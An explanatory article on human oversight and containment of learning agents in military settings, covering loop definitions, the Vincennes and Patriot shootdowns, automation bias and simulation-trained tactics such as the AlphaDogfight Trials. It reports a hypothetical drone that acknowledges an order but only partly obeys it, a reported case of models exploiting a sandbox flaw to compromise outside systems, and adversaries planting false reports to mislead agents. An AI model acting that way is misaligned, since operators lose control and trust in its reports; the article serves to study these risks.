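# Human oversight and containment of autonomous learning systems in adversarial settings

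## Learning agents, sandboxes and human control

Human oversight of autonomous learning systems means watching, limiting and stopping software that has learned how to act, rather than software that follows rules a programmer wrote. Containment means keeping the software's actions and their effects within the limits its operators authorised. Armed forces and security services need both for drones, air defences, computer networks and planning tools in adversarial settings, where an opponent adapts to the software and tries to deceive, disrupt or defeat it.

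In a hypothetical small reconnaissance mission, an army trains the control software of eight drones in a simulator, then sends them to watch a contested river crossing. The enemy jams the radio link, so the operator's picture arrives late or not at all. It also feeds the drones false signals that resemble a valuable target on the bank. While the jamming lasts, the software may determine whether the drones keep watching, fly home or pass the target on to the artillery.

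*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a hypothetical mission much like this one, but without the jamming. After 23 minutes, false sensor data arrive, and three of the eight drones become highly confident that the target is real. The commander orders the group to disregard it. Two of the three comply fully, but the third acknowledges the order and then moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the spot. Nobody has flown this mission, and its figures are illustrative, but jamming and forged signals are routine in the war in Ukraine.

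### Learning by trial and error

A learning agent is software that chooses its actions using a rule, called a policy, learned from data or from trial and error. The policy takes the agent's observations, such as camera images, position and speed, and returns an action, such as a turn or a transmission.

Reinforcement learning is a way to learn a policy by trial and error. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it, the agent observes a state *x*ₜ at time *t* and applies an action *u*ₜ. It then receives the next state *x*ₜ₊₁ and a number *r*ₜ, the reward, which indicates how well it is doing. A training program adjusts the policy over many such steps to increase the total reward.

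For the river mission, a designer might award one point for every second the crossing is in view and subtract 100 for a collision. This reward does not account for the enemy's guns. If the simulator also omits them, a policy that hovers low over the far bank earns the maximum score, and the designer may not discover the omission until the drones come under fire.

Engineers start training an agent in a sandbox because it crashes constantly at first. A sandbox is a simulator or isolated computer environment whose operators intend the agent's actions to have no effect outside it. Simulators are also fast, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that modern ones run large batches of trials in parallel on graphics processors. The same textbook says that staged tests on real hardware must follow, because differences between the sandbox and the world,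 known as the simulation gap, can make a learned tactic fail or do harm outside.

The gap between an agent's performance in simulation and in the real world depends partly on how it practised. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), a software agent named Bob refined a robot arm's control program in simulation only. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on a real arm, with 20 trials per experiment. The version Bob refined alone averaged 0% success across four related tasks, while the version refined with the cooperation of a second agent, Alice, averaged 92.5%. Moving objects with a robot arm is very different from watching a river under fire, but the experiment shows that choices made in the simulator can greatly affect real-world performance.

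It also shows that a "learning" agent may have stopped learning by the time it is deployed. Freezing a policy helps oversight because operators use the same version that testers examined, but an opponent can keep adapting to the frozen policy.

### Agents that run on language models

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer written prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how such a model can serve as the policy, with the prompt describing the situation and the answer determining the next action. A language-model agent repeats this step, planning in text and acting through software tools. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, illustrates the change with the example of a holiday. A generative tool suggests the best time to visit Italy, whereas an agentic system books the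 flights and the hotel.

For a supervisor, the practical difference between a language-model agent and a classic reinforcement-learning agent is how people tell each one what they want. Designers specify what they want from a reinforcement-learning agent through the reward, before the mission, and the finished policy typically turns sensor readings into control commands. Agents of this type have flown dogfights, but nobody can brief them in ordinary language. A language-model agent takes its orders in ordinary language on the day and has to interpret them. Sahoo points out that a drone flying between programmed waypoints cannot misinterpret an instruction. A language-model agent can, and an enemy can exploit this by planting a false report in its working material to change how it interprets a genuine order. The supervisor does get a plan in readable text, though the plan may not be a reliable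 guide to what the agent will do.

The two types overlap more than they used to because developers now train language models by reinforcement learning. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes these models as "learnable policies". An agent trained this way can misread an order and can also have habits it learned from a badly chosen reward.

### In, on and out of the loop

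Engineers and officers place a supervisory layer around such agents. This layer is any person or mechanism outside the agent that watches it and can limit, pause or stop it. When the layer is a person, public debate mostly uses three labels, which Human Rights Watch defined for weapons in 2012. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) repeats the definitions before arguing that the US Department of Defense should abandon them.

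A person is *in the loop* when the system can use force only on a human command. One example is a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it has a target to crash into) whose operator must approve each strike. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself but an operator can override it. Many close-in weapon systems, which shoot down incoming missiles at short range, work this way. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes that their operators can cancel or suspend an attack. A person is *out of the loop* when the system selects and strikes targets without human approval or supervision. An old example is the landmine, which does not learn.

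None of this settles whether a person could change the outcome in time. The answer depends partly on which steps the loop includes. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a discussion card made with the British defence laboratory Dstl, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The same shot can be described as having a human in the loop, because the pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and fires, or out of the loop, because the missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and steers into it.

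DiNapoli adds that the labels set no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement, so somebody who clicks "approve" on every prompt counts as in the loop. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, explains why even a decent, well-trained officer may do this, and warns that the human in the loop may then be "ornamental". Operators of air-defence systems sometimes have only seconds to authorise fire, which is too little time to assess a target critically. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and stress makes it worse.

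It helps to put the matter as a sum. A person can change the outcome only if

*time to see + time to judge + time for the command to take effect < time until the action is irrevocable.*

Suppose the artillery fires 20 seconds after the false target appears at the river. An operator who sees the picture after 3 seconds, needs 10 seconds to judge it and needs 2 more to get a command through has 5 seconds to spare. If jamming delays the picture by another 6 seconds, the command arrives a second too late, though the operator is still formally on the loop. If jamming blocks the command altogether, the drones are in practice operating out of the loop, even though their software is unchanged. Sahoo therefore treats control as a matter of degree that a commander should measure throughout a mission.

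The labels also leave out the decisions people make earlier, when they choose the training data, run the tests and set the place and hours of use, a criticism both Bode and DiNapoli make. These decisions matter to the argument of Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, that armed forces can permissibly use systems that select and engage targets with no human input or oversight at the time. That argument is easier to accept when users understand the system's behaviour well and have chosen its surroundings, and hardest to accept when an enemy is changing those surroundings.

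### Containment: place, reach and authority

People use "containment" for three things. Physical containment limits where a system can go. The limit can come from a boundary of map coordinates, a small fuel tank, or a mounting that fixes a gun to one spot. According to the ICRC, many existing autonomous weapons are immobile, and militaries use most of them only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. In March 2026 the ICRC (2026) called for a new international instrument with limits on the duration, scale and geographic scope of operation, along with human supervision and timely deactivation.

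Digital containment limits what a system can reach. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, divides the task into restricting the model's tools, preventing an escape into the host machine and controlling the model's network contact with other systems. AISI's test program runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states that all such arrangements depend on every relevant effect passing through the sandbox's controls. A single helper program left outside those controls, or one unfiltered channel, is a way out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing exploited a flaw in their sandbox and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for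 sharing AI models.

Containment in authority concerns what an agent may do without asking. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose permission settings range from full autonomy to user approval of every tool call. A permission rule is weaker than a technical barrier, because an agent may well be able to reach a file it isn't allowed to change. Permissions also apply to one step at a time, and Sahoo observes that a series of minor, individually authorised steps can add up to an irreversible outcome.

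A system can satisfy all these limits and still cause harm outside them. The river drones might stay inside their coordinates, use only the approved network and do nothing but report targets, which their orders allow. If the artillery fires at a location because of a false report, the shells hit whatever is actually there.

### What an opponent changes

Engineers who test a machine for peacetime use can often treat its errors as random. If each of the eight drones has a 1% chance of mistaking a harmless object for a target, independently of the others, the chance that three or more do so is about 1 in 18,500. An operator could then reasonably take agreement among three drones as confirmation. But an opponent can cause errors that are not independent. Drones that share a policy tend to share its weaknesses, so one well-made false signal can fool several at once, and an enemy who finds a signal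 that works will send it again. The drones' agreement may then mean only that the deception succeeded. The ICRC concludes that hacking, spoofing and deliberate deception make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) reports a simple example of a provoked error, described by a Ukrainian officer. When jammed, some Russian drones turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. The officer's unit switches its jammer on and off so that the drone repeatedly turns back and comes forward until it runs out of fuel. For a time the unit also forged a command that made drones disconnect from their operators and fall to the ground. This is one unit's account of its own successes, but the jamming trick requires only a predictable reaction, and a learned policy has many. Because nobody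 wrote these reactions down, the enemy may find them before the drone's operators do.

Jamming also lets the enemy cut the link to the supervisor, probably when the supervisor is most needed. One remedy is to control the drone through a trailing optical fibre, which has no radio signal to jam and allows a person to call off a strike. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Another remedy is to make the drone less dependent on the link, but then a person cannot call off a strike when the link is jammed. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

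Finally, stopping has drawbacks. A factory robot that halts when in doubt produces less. If the river drones fly home whenever they lose contact, an enemy with a jammer can cross unobserved, and if they stay, they may act on false information with nobody able to correct them. Sahoo uses the term "denial-of-governance" for attacks that deliberately trigger an agent's safety restrictions to take it out of action. A stop rule for use against an opponent therefore has to work even when the opponent knows about it and tries to trigger it.

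Anyone who deploys such agents faces three questions: what the agents discover in the sandbox, including tactics their designers never had in mind; what human or automatic supervisors can catch in time to act; and what happens when neither the training nor the supervision is enough.

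## Operators and automatic air defences before machine learning

Decades before any weapon learned its own behaviour, armed forces had to work out what a supervisor can catch in time. By the 1980s, automatic air defences could follow many aircraft at once and launch within seconds, and the accepted safeguard was a trained operator with a veto. The US military later wrote this down as a requirement for "positive human control", a forerunner of the human judgement that DoD Directive 3000.09 now requires. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, reports that nobody clearly defined the phrase and that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the controls would satisfy it. Hawley is a US Army engineering psychologist whose work on the Patriot missile system goes back more than 35 years.

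Giving a person the authority to prevent a shot failed as a safeguard on a warship in 1988 and twice during the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's airlines and air force shared. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers and displays. A missile from the ship hit the airliner seven minutes and eight seconds after the radar first detected it, killing all 290 people aboard.

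The ship's computer recorded the flight correctly. According to data extracted from the ship's tapes for the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the aircraft climbed steadily until the missile struck at 13,500 feet, and its transponder sent only a code in Mode III, which civil aircraft use. The crew, however, reported an F-14 fighter descending and gaining speed as it approached.

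The crew identified the track as an F-14 because of a single misleading signal. The sailor responsible for identification queried the new track with a device whose search range did not follow the aircraft, and he left the range set near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The device briefly displayed a military code. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Another crew member then labelled the track "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain.

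Those screens could not display altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, an operator had to read its altitude from a small console display and compare it with an earlier reading. When the airliner was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began calling out that its altitude was falling, eventually shouting. The captain's main air-warfare adviser had the correct figure on the console in front of him but passed the report on without looking. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which a person already sure that he is watching an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also considered it possible that the petty officer had simply confused altitude with range, which was falling.

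Captain Will Rogers first heard of a possible threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, because he was also directing the gun battle and one of his guns had jammed. Rogers had other checks, but they were weak. The airline timetable was in the room, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. The airliner's pilots did not answer radio warnings, probably because they were busy with the climb and were not listening to the distress frequency. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

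The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the aircraft climbing, and some of them took it for an airliner. The ship's captain judged that it was no threat. His decision was easier because he wasn't in a gun battle and the aircraft wasn't heading for his ship, but the information he needed was available.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. He recommended showing altitude on the large screens, making the identification device follow the selected aircraft and adding simulated airliners to exercises. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci promised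 modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody faced disciplinary action, and Carlucci had Crist's letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser withdrawn.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot crews of 2003 made the opposite mistake and trusted a computer that was wrong. Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps an operator in the loop, while its automatic mode puts the operator on the loop, so the system fires unless somebody stops it. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less to confuse it. The Army at first told crews not to use this mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for step-by-step human control. Crews switched to automatic, it appeared to work,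 and the Army came to trust it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing both airmen. The crew's display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, got no answer, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

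The query failed because of faults on both sides. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted queries but lacked the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The British board of inquiry thought that seeing it would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado. Waiting might also have helped, because the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

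US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British board's account is more useful because it lists eight contributory factors, and a silent transponder does not by itself make an aircraft look like a missile. Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The board wanted narrower criteria based on the missiles Iraq had. On the British side, reviewers recommended a transponder check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure.

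After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept Patriot units in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. Days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes that the interceptor's own radar seeker, with no real missile to detect, picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, died.

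After the officer gave that order, the only human check left was to abort the interceptor in flight. An Army board thought he had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, also did not blame the crews, according to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database.

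Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one in every 20,500. But US units fired on only nine real missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) calls that rate unacceptable. When real attacks are this rare, a large share of alarms can be false even if the system misidentifies very few aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that a largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, better identification equipment and better links between air defence systems.

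After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes but, as Hawley points out, also effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile may land before a crew can get permission to fire. The U.S. Army later reported changes to hardware, software and procedures. By 2017 trainees were learning to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley found that their courses had not become much longer. Crews in operational tests still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script.

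### Why monitoring is harder than doing

Human-factors researchers call these crews' work supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who did much to develop the idea, described a person who gives a computer instructions, watches it work and steps in when necessary, while the computer handles control from moment to moment. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided such tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

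On the ten-step scale of automation, Patriot's semi-automatic mode corresponds roughly to step five, where a person must approve an action, and its automatic mode to step six, where a person has only a limited time to veto it. The four stages make it easier to see where each shootdown went wrong.

| Stage | Vincennes, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar tracked the airliner correctly | Radar tracked the aircraft; the identification query failed | Interference created a false track |
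| Analysing it | Crew misidentified the aircraft and misreported its altitude | Computer classified the aircraft as a missile | Computer classified the false track as a missile |
| Choosing an action | Captain decided to fire | Crew accepted the classification and decided to fire | Officer meant only to prepare |
| Carrying it out | Crew launched | Crew launched | System launched automatically |

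A veto acts on the last two stages, but in all three cases the trouble began earlier, and the person with the veto was working from wrong information. Adding an approval step does not correct that information. In the F/A-18 case, the extra step also gave an ordinary order a second meaning, which the officer either did not know or forgot.

Hawley argues that people are very bad at monitoring automated systems, even though the computer does most of the work. Attention fades when nothing happens for hours, and a general who commanded the Army's air defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who rarely control the system also lose track of what it is doing, so they notice faults later and need longer to take over. Their skills decay too, and although simulator sessions help, trainers find it hard to recreate the extreme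 situations in which a person most needs to intervene.

Designers often make this worse by automating whatever they can and leaving operators the rest. Hawley found that Patriot's designers paid little attention to what the remaining tasks were or whether people could do them. Pre-war tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach operator training. Hawley had described the general danger in a 1992 working paper, and an investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Hawley himself reports this remark, and he concedes that his field can predict what kinds of error will occur far better than when or how often they will occur.

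Ding (2024) places more responsibility on the people who buy and build the software. Drawing on four US military case studies, including the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, Ding argues that the choices procurement officials and contractors made about developing software were central to how it added to the risk of accidents, though human error also played a part. This fits much of Hawley's evidence. By the time realistic tests revealed what operators could not do, a programme usually had neither the time nor the money for a redesign.

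### How strong is automation bias?

We cannot tell from accidents alone how often people defer to machines, because investigators rarely study the occasions when deference worked. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a simulated flying task alone with people who had help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to alert participants to an event, they missed it more often than those who worked alone. Some also followed the computer's wrong advice when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

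In a survey experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to air defence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and the aid's described competence also affected the results. A modest amount of training could therefore produce more misplaced trust than none, which is worrying for an army that teaches crews what a system does but not how it fails. However, the respondents were members of the public answering a survey, without the pressure of combat.

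Time pressure is the other common explanation. ARI, a US advocacy group, wants the law to give people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. It cites research, including a laboratory study of drivers, which suggests that people need at least three seconds to form a basic picture of a situation and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. ARI also says that the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds. The British board put the time at about a minute, and its figure is more reliable because it had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder.

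The Patriot crew and the officers on Vincennes all had far more than five seconds. The Vincennes officers would have needed only a moment to read the altitude from the console. The Patriot crew had no new information to consider, because their query had failed and they could not see the wider air picture. A minimum delay can help only if the operator has an independent source of information and a reason to consult it.

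### The case for automation

Automation can also prevent mistakes, and it might have prevented the loss of Iran Air 655. Aegis had the correct altitude while several people had it wrong. Crowe pointed out that Aegis was not designed to identify aircraft types, so it could not have made the whole decision, but a prominent arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have corrected the crew.

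Patriot's record against real missiles was good. Crews engaged all nine that threatened defended areas, and the Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one, with no damage or deaths on the ground. Hawley accepts that automatic operation is necessary when many missiles arrive together, because a crew that trusts the system too little and insists on checking each one could be overwhelmed.

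People also fire on the wrong target when no automatic weapon has chosen it. In 1987 an Iraqi pilot mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. During the 2003 invasion, a US F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, though nobody was hurt. The attack on Stark led the United States to remind its captains that they did not have to wait for the first shot, and Rogers had this in mind a year later. A rule that delays every engagement may give a crew time to notice a mistake, but it could also lead to the loss of the ship.

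A fair test would compare the whole team of people and machines with the realistic alternative, on the same mix of friendly and hostile traffic. Neither the shootdowns nor the experiments provide that comparison, but they give good reason to doubt that a veto is enough on its own.

### What carried over to learning systems

The difficulties on the human side carried over almost unchanged. In December 2024, 36 years after Vincennes, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports many causes, some of them systemic. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) studies Iran Air 655 and the Patriot cases alongside the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Tehran in 2020. It warns that decades of automatic air defence have made a reduced human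 role seem normal. Proposals for more active supervision have to deal with inattentive operators and missing radio links, which a learned policy doesn't fix.

The ability to find the faulty rule did not carry over to learning systems. Crowe's first public account of Iran Air 655 said the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how Fogarty's findings overturned it. His team had the system's second-by-second data and a record of many of the buttons that operators pressed, though the tapes from Vincennes did not preserve actions at the captain's own console. In Iraq, the Defense Science Board often lacked the data to establish exact causes, but the weapon's instructions could still be read. After the Tornado's loss, investigators could see that the classification criteria were too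 broad and recommend narrower ones.

A learned policy has no such list of criteria. Investigators can record its inputs and replay them, and a frozen policy may well repeat its mistake, but the reason for the mistake lies in a large set of numbers that training adjusted. ARI gives the example of Maven, a US military system that finds objects in images. Its training images came largely from Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine until developers added images taken there. Maven's users found this mismatch by trying the system in a new place, whereas an engineer could have read Patriot's criteria before the war and noticed that they did not suit Iraq.

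## Learning tactics in simulation, from the AlphaDogfight Trials to today

The numbers that make up a learned policy come from practice, often millions of attempts in a simulator. Investigators may not be able to interpret the policy, but they can examine what the agent observed during practice, which actions it could take, how the simulator scored it and which opponents it met. A flaw in any of these can produce a tactic that wins in the simulator but fails outside it.

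### How an agent finds a tactic

A simulated fighter aircraft can learn to shoot down another by trial and error. At each step, the agent flying it observes the position and speed of both aircraft, moves the controls and receives a reward. The training program then makes actions that led to more reward more likely in similar situations. At first the agent acts almost at random and soon hits the ground. When a turn happens to point its nose at the opponent, the reward rises and the training program makes that turn slightly more likely. After many thousands of matches, the agent may appear to follow a plan that nobody programmed, such as climbing, waiting for the opponent to turn and diving in behind it.

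Reinforcement learning works badly if rewards come too rarely. An agent that earns points only for hits may never score one by chance, and so have nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, for instance for pointing closer to the opponent, which is called reward shaping. This speeds up learning, but it also builds the designer's opinion of good flying into the agent.

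The agent also needs opponents. In self-play it fights copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. But tactics can beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so the newest version may beat the previous one and still lose to an older one. Trainers therefore often keep old versions in the pool of opponents, along with some scripted by hand.

### Exploration and temperature

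An agent that settles on the first tactic that works may never find a better one. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning deals with this by paying the agent a bonus for varying its choices. The training program looks for the policy π that maximises

*the expected sum over time of* [ *r*ₜ + α *H*(π(· | *s*ₜ)) ]

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at time *t* and *s*ₜ is the state. *H* is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices across actions. If the policy picks action *a* with probability π(*a*), its entropy is −Σ π(*a*) ln π(*a*). This is zero when the policy always picks the same action and highest when every action is equally likely. The temperature α sets how much weight entropy gets relative to reward.

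When an agent makes a single choice between two tactics worth 1.0 and 0.9, the best policy under this objective picks each with a probability proportional to e^(value/α), where α is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds in favour of the better tactic are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so the agent picks it about 73% of the time. Its average reward drops to 0.973, but the entropy bonus adds 0.058, for a total of 1.031, compared with 1.0 for an agent that always picks the better tactic. At a temperature of 0.01, the odds rise to about 22,000 to 1, and the agent almost always picks the better tactic.

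The temperature therefore affects which tactics testers see. At a high setting, the system keeps trying the runner-up, which helps if the estimate of 0.9 was wrong or if an analyst wants to know the range of tactics an enemy might try. At a low setting, its behaviour is more consistent and easier to test, but it rarely tries the alternatives. The bonus also does not depend on whether a tactic is acceptable. If a lawful and an unlawful tactic earn the same reward, the objective favours trying both equally often.

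### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest for programs that fly a simulated F-16 in a one-on-one dogfight, with eight finalists. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, PHANG-MAN, in enough detail to trace many of its behaviors to the contest's rules and the rewards used in training.

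The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator on JSBSim, an open-source flight model with a reputation for accuracy. Each agent moved the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. A match lasted up to 300 seconds, so each agent could issue up to 15,000 commands.

Nobody fired any simulated bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide extending from the aircraft's nose, at a distance *d* between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

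*D* = (3000 − *d*) / 2500

and zero outside that range. An opponent 500 feet away therefore lost health at a rate of 1 per second, one at 1,750 feet at half that rate, and one at 3,000 feet not at all. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or it dropped below 1,000 feet. If neither happened within the time limit, the match was a draw.

Because this score was so hard to earn by accident, the team shaped the rewards. It trained three policies separately:

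- **Control Zone** earned rewards for getting into the area behind the opponent's tail from which the opponent cannot easily shake off a pursuer.
- **Aggressive Shooter** earned the most for hits at close range, where damage is greatest, and often left itself open to a counterattack.
- **Conservative Shooter** earned the same for hits at any distance, so it held on to a scoring position even if each hit was worth little.

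A fourth network, the policy selector, chose ten times a second which of the three should fly. The team froze the three policies before training the selector, so that they would not change while it learned. This division also let the agent give more weight to distant rewards. Training discounted future rewards by 1% per step. The three flying policies took 50 steps a second, so a reward ten seconds away counted for less than 1% of its full value in their training. It still counted for about 37% in the selector's training, because the selector took only ten steps a second.

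PHANG-MAN first trained against easy scripted opponents. Once it won more often than it lost, the team added earlier versions of the agent, its individual policies and imitations of rival entries. It trained against thirty opponents besides itself and faced the harder ones more often. The flying policies took up to a month to train, and the selector took up to a week. In the team's own tests against three benchmark opponents, the submitted version won 62 to 65% of its matches, lost 15 to 26% and drew the rest.

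At the final event, PHANG-MAN won its semi-final and finished second to the agent from Heron Systems, a small company. PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, taking aggressive shots head-on and from the side. Heron's agent beat a human F-16 pilot by the same score.

Five matches is a small sample, and an agent with a true win rate of only 55% against a given pilot would still win five in a row about one time in 20. But two agents won 5–0, which makes luck a poor explanation, and it is fair to conclude that the best agents flew this particular game better than very good pilots did.

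The simulator made the agents' task easier by giving each one its opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation and remaining health, with no sensor noise. A pilot has to find the other aircraft by eye or with imperfect instruments, can lose sight of it in a hard turn, and has no gauge that shows how damaged it is. Exact positions matter especially for this weapon because its cone is only about 105 feet across at 3,000 feet, so an error of a few dozen feet in the opponent's estimated position could turn a hit into a miss. The trials showed what an agent can do when it knows exactly where the enemy is, but did not test how well it would fly with data from real sensors. Pope and colleagues list imperfect information and varied simulator settings as future work, and DARPA's wider programme later moved on to flights in real aircraft.

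The team also found that identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics processors. Pope and colleagues suspect the way each chip rounds numbers. Repeated 50 times a second, these differences were sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The team responded by training with the inputs cut to six decimal places and the outputs to two. Freezing a policy therefore does not guarantee that it will behave in use as it did in testing. Operators also need to run it on the same hardware, or somebody needs to check that the hardware makes no difference.

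### From dogfights to courses of action

A commander planning an operation has a harder problem than a pilot in a duel, because every additional unit increases the number of possible plans. Black and Darken (2024), in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, point out that no AI agent had yet generally outperformed people at complex wargames. Their approach, developed at the US Naval Postgraduate School, extends PHANG-MAN's policy selector into a hierarchy. A "commander" network sets goals for "managers", which set goals for the "operators" that move individual units.

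Their agent also has a library of behaviours, some learned and some scripted. Before each move, it predicts the final score each behaviour would produce and uses the one with the best predicted score. This method did 62.6% better than the best single behaviour. But each prediction assumes the enemy will follow a particular known pattern, so the advantage could shrink against an enemy who does something else.

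Red Force Response uses the same methods to search for what an enemy might do. The consultancy Frazer-Nash built it for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. Chance, Pender and colleagues presented it in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a paper in NATO proceedings. By military convention, the user's own side is Blue and the enemy is Red. The planner describes a Blue plan, and an agent commanding Red's forces practises against that plan until it finds ways to win.

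The tool's best-known result comes from an air scenario. Red had strike aircraft, fighters, aircraft that attack air defences, and a satellite, and had to stop Blue's armour from capturing two bridges. Every ten seconds of simulated time, a unit could move one square or use its weapon. Red scored a point for each Blue unit it destroyed and another for destroying all the armour, and received a small penalty for every step it took. After 17,587 practice campaigns, Red won 91% of 200 test campaigns, compared with 27% for a plan defined by a person.

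Chance and colleagues used playbacks and maps of where the agent's aircraft spent their time to work out its tactics. Its fighters gathered in the southwest to shoot down the Blue aircraft heading to bomb Red's satellite ground station, and so kept the satellite picture available. The aircraft assigned to attack air defences waited at the edge of missile range until they could all strike together.

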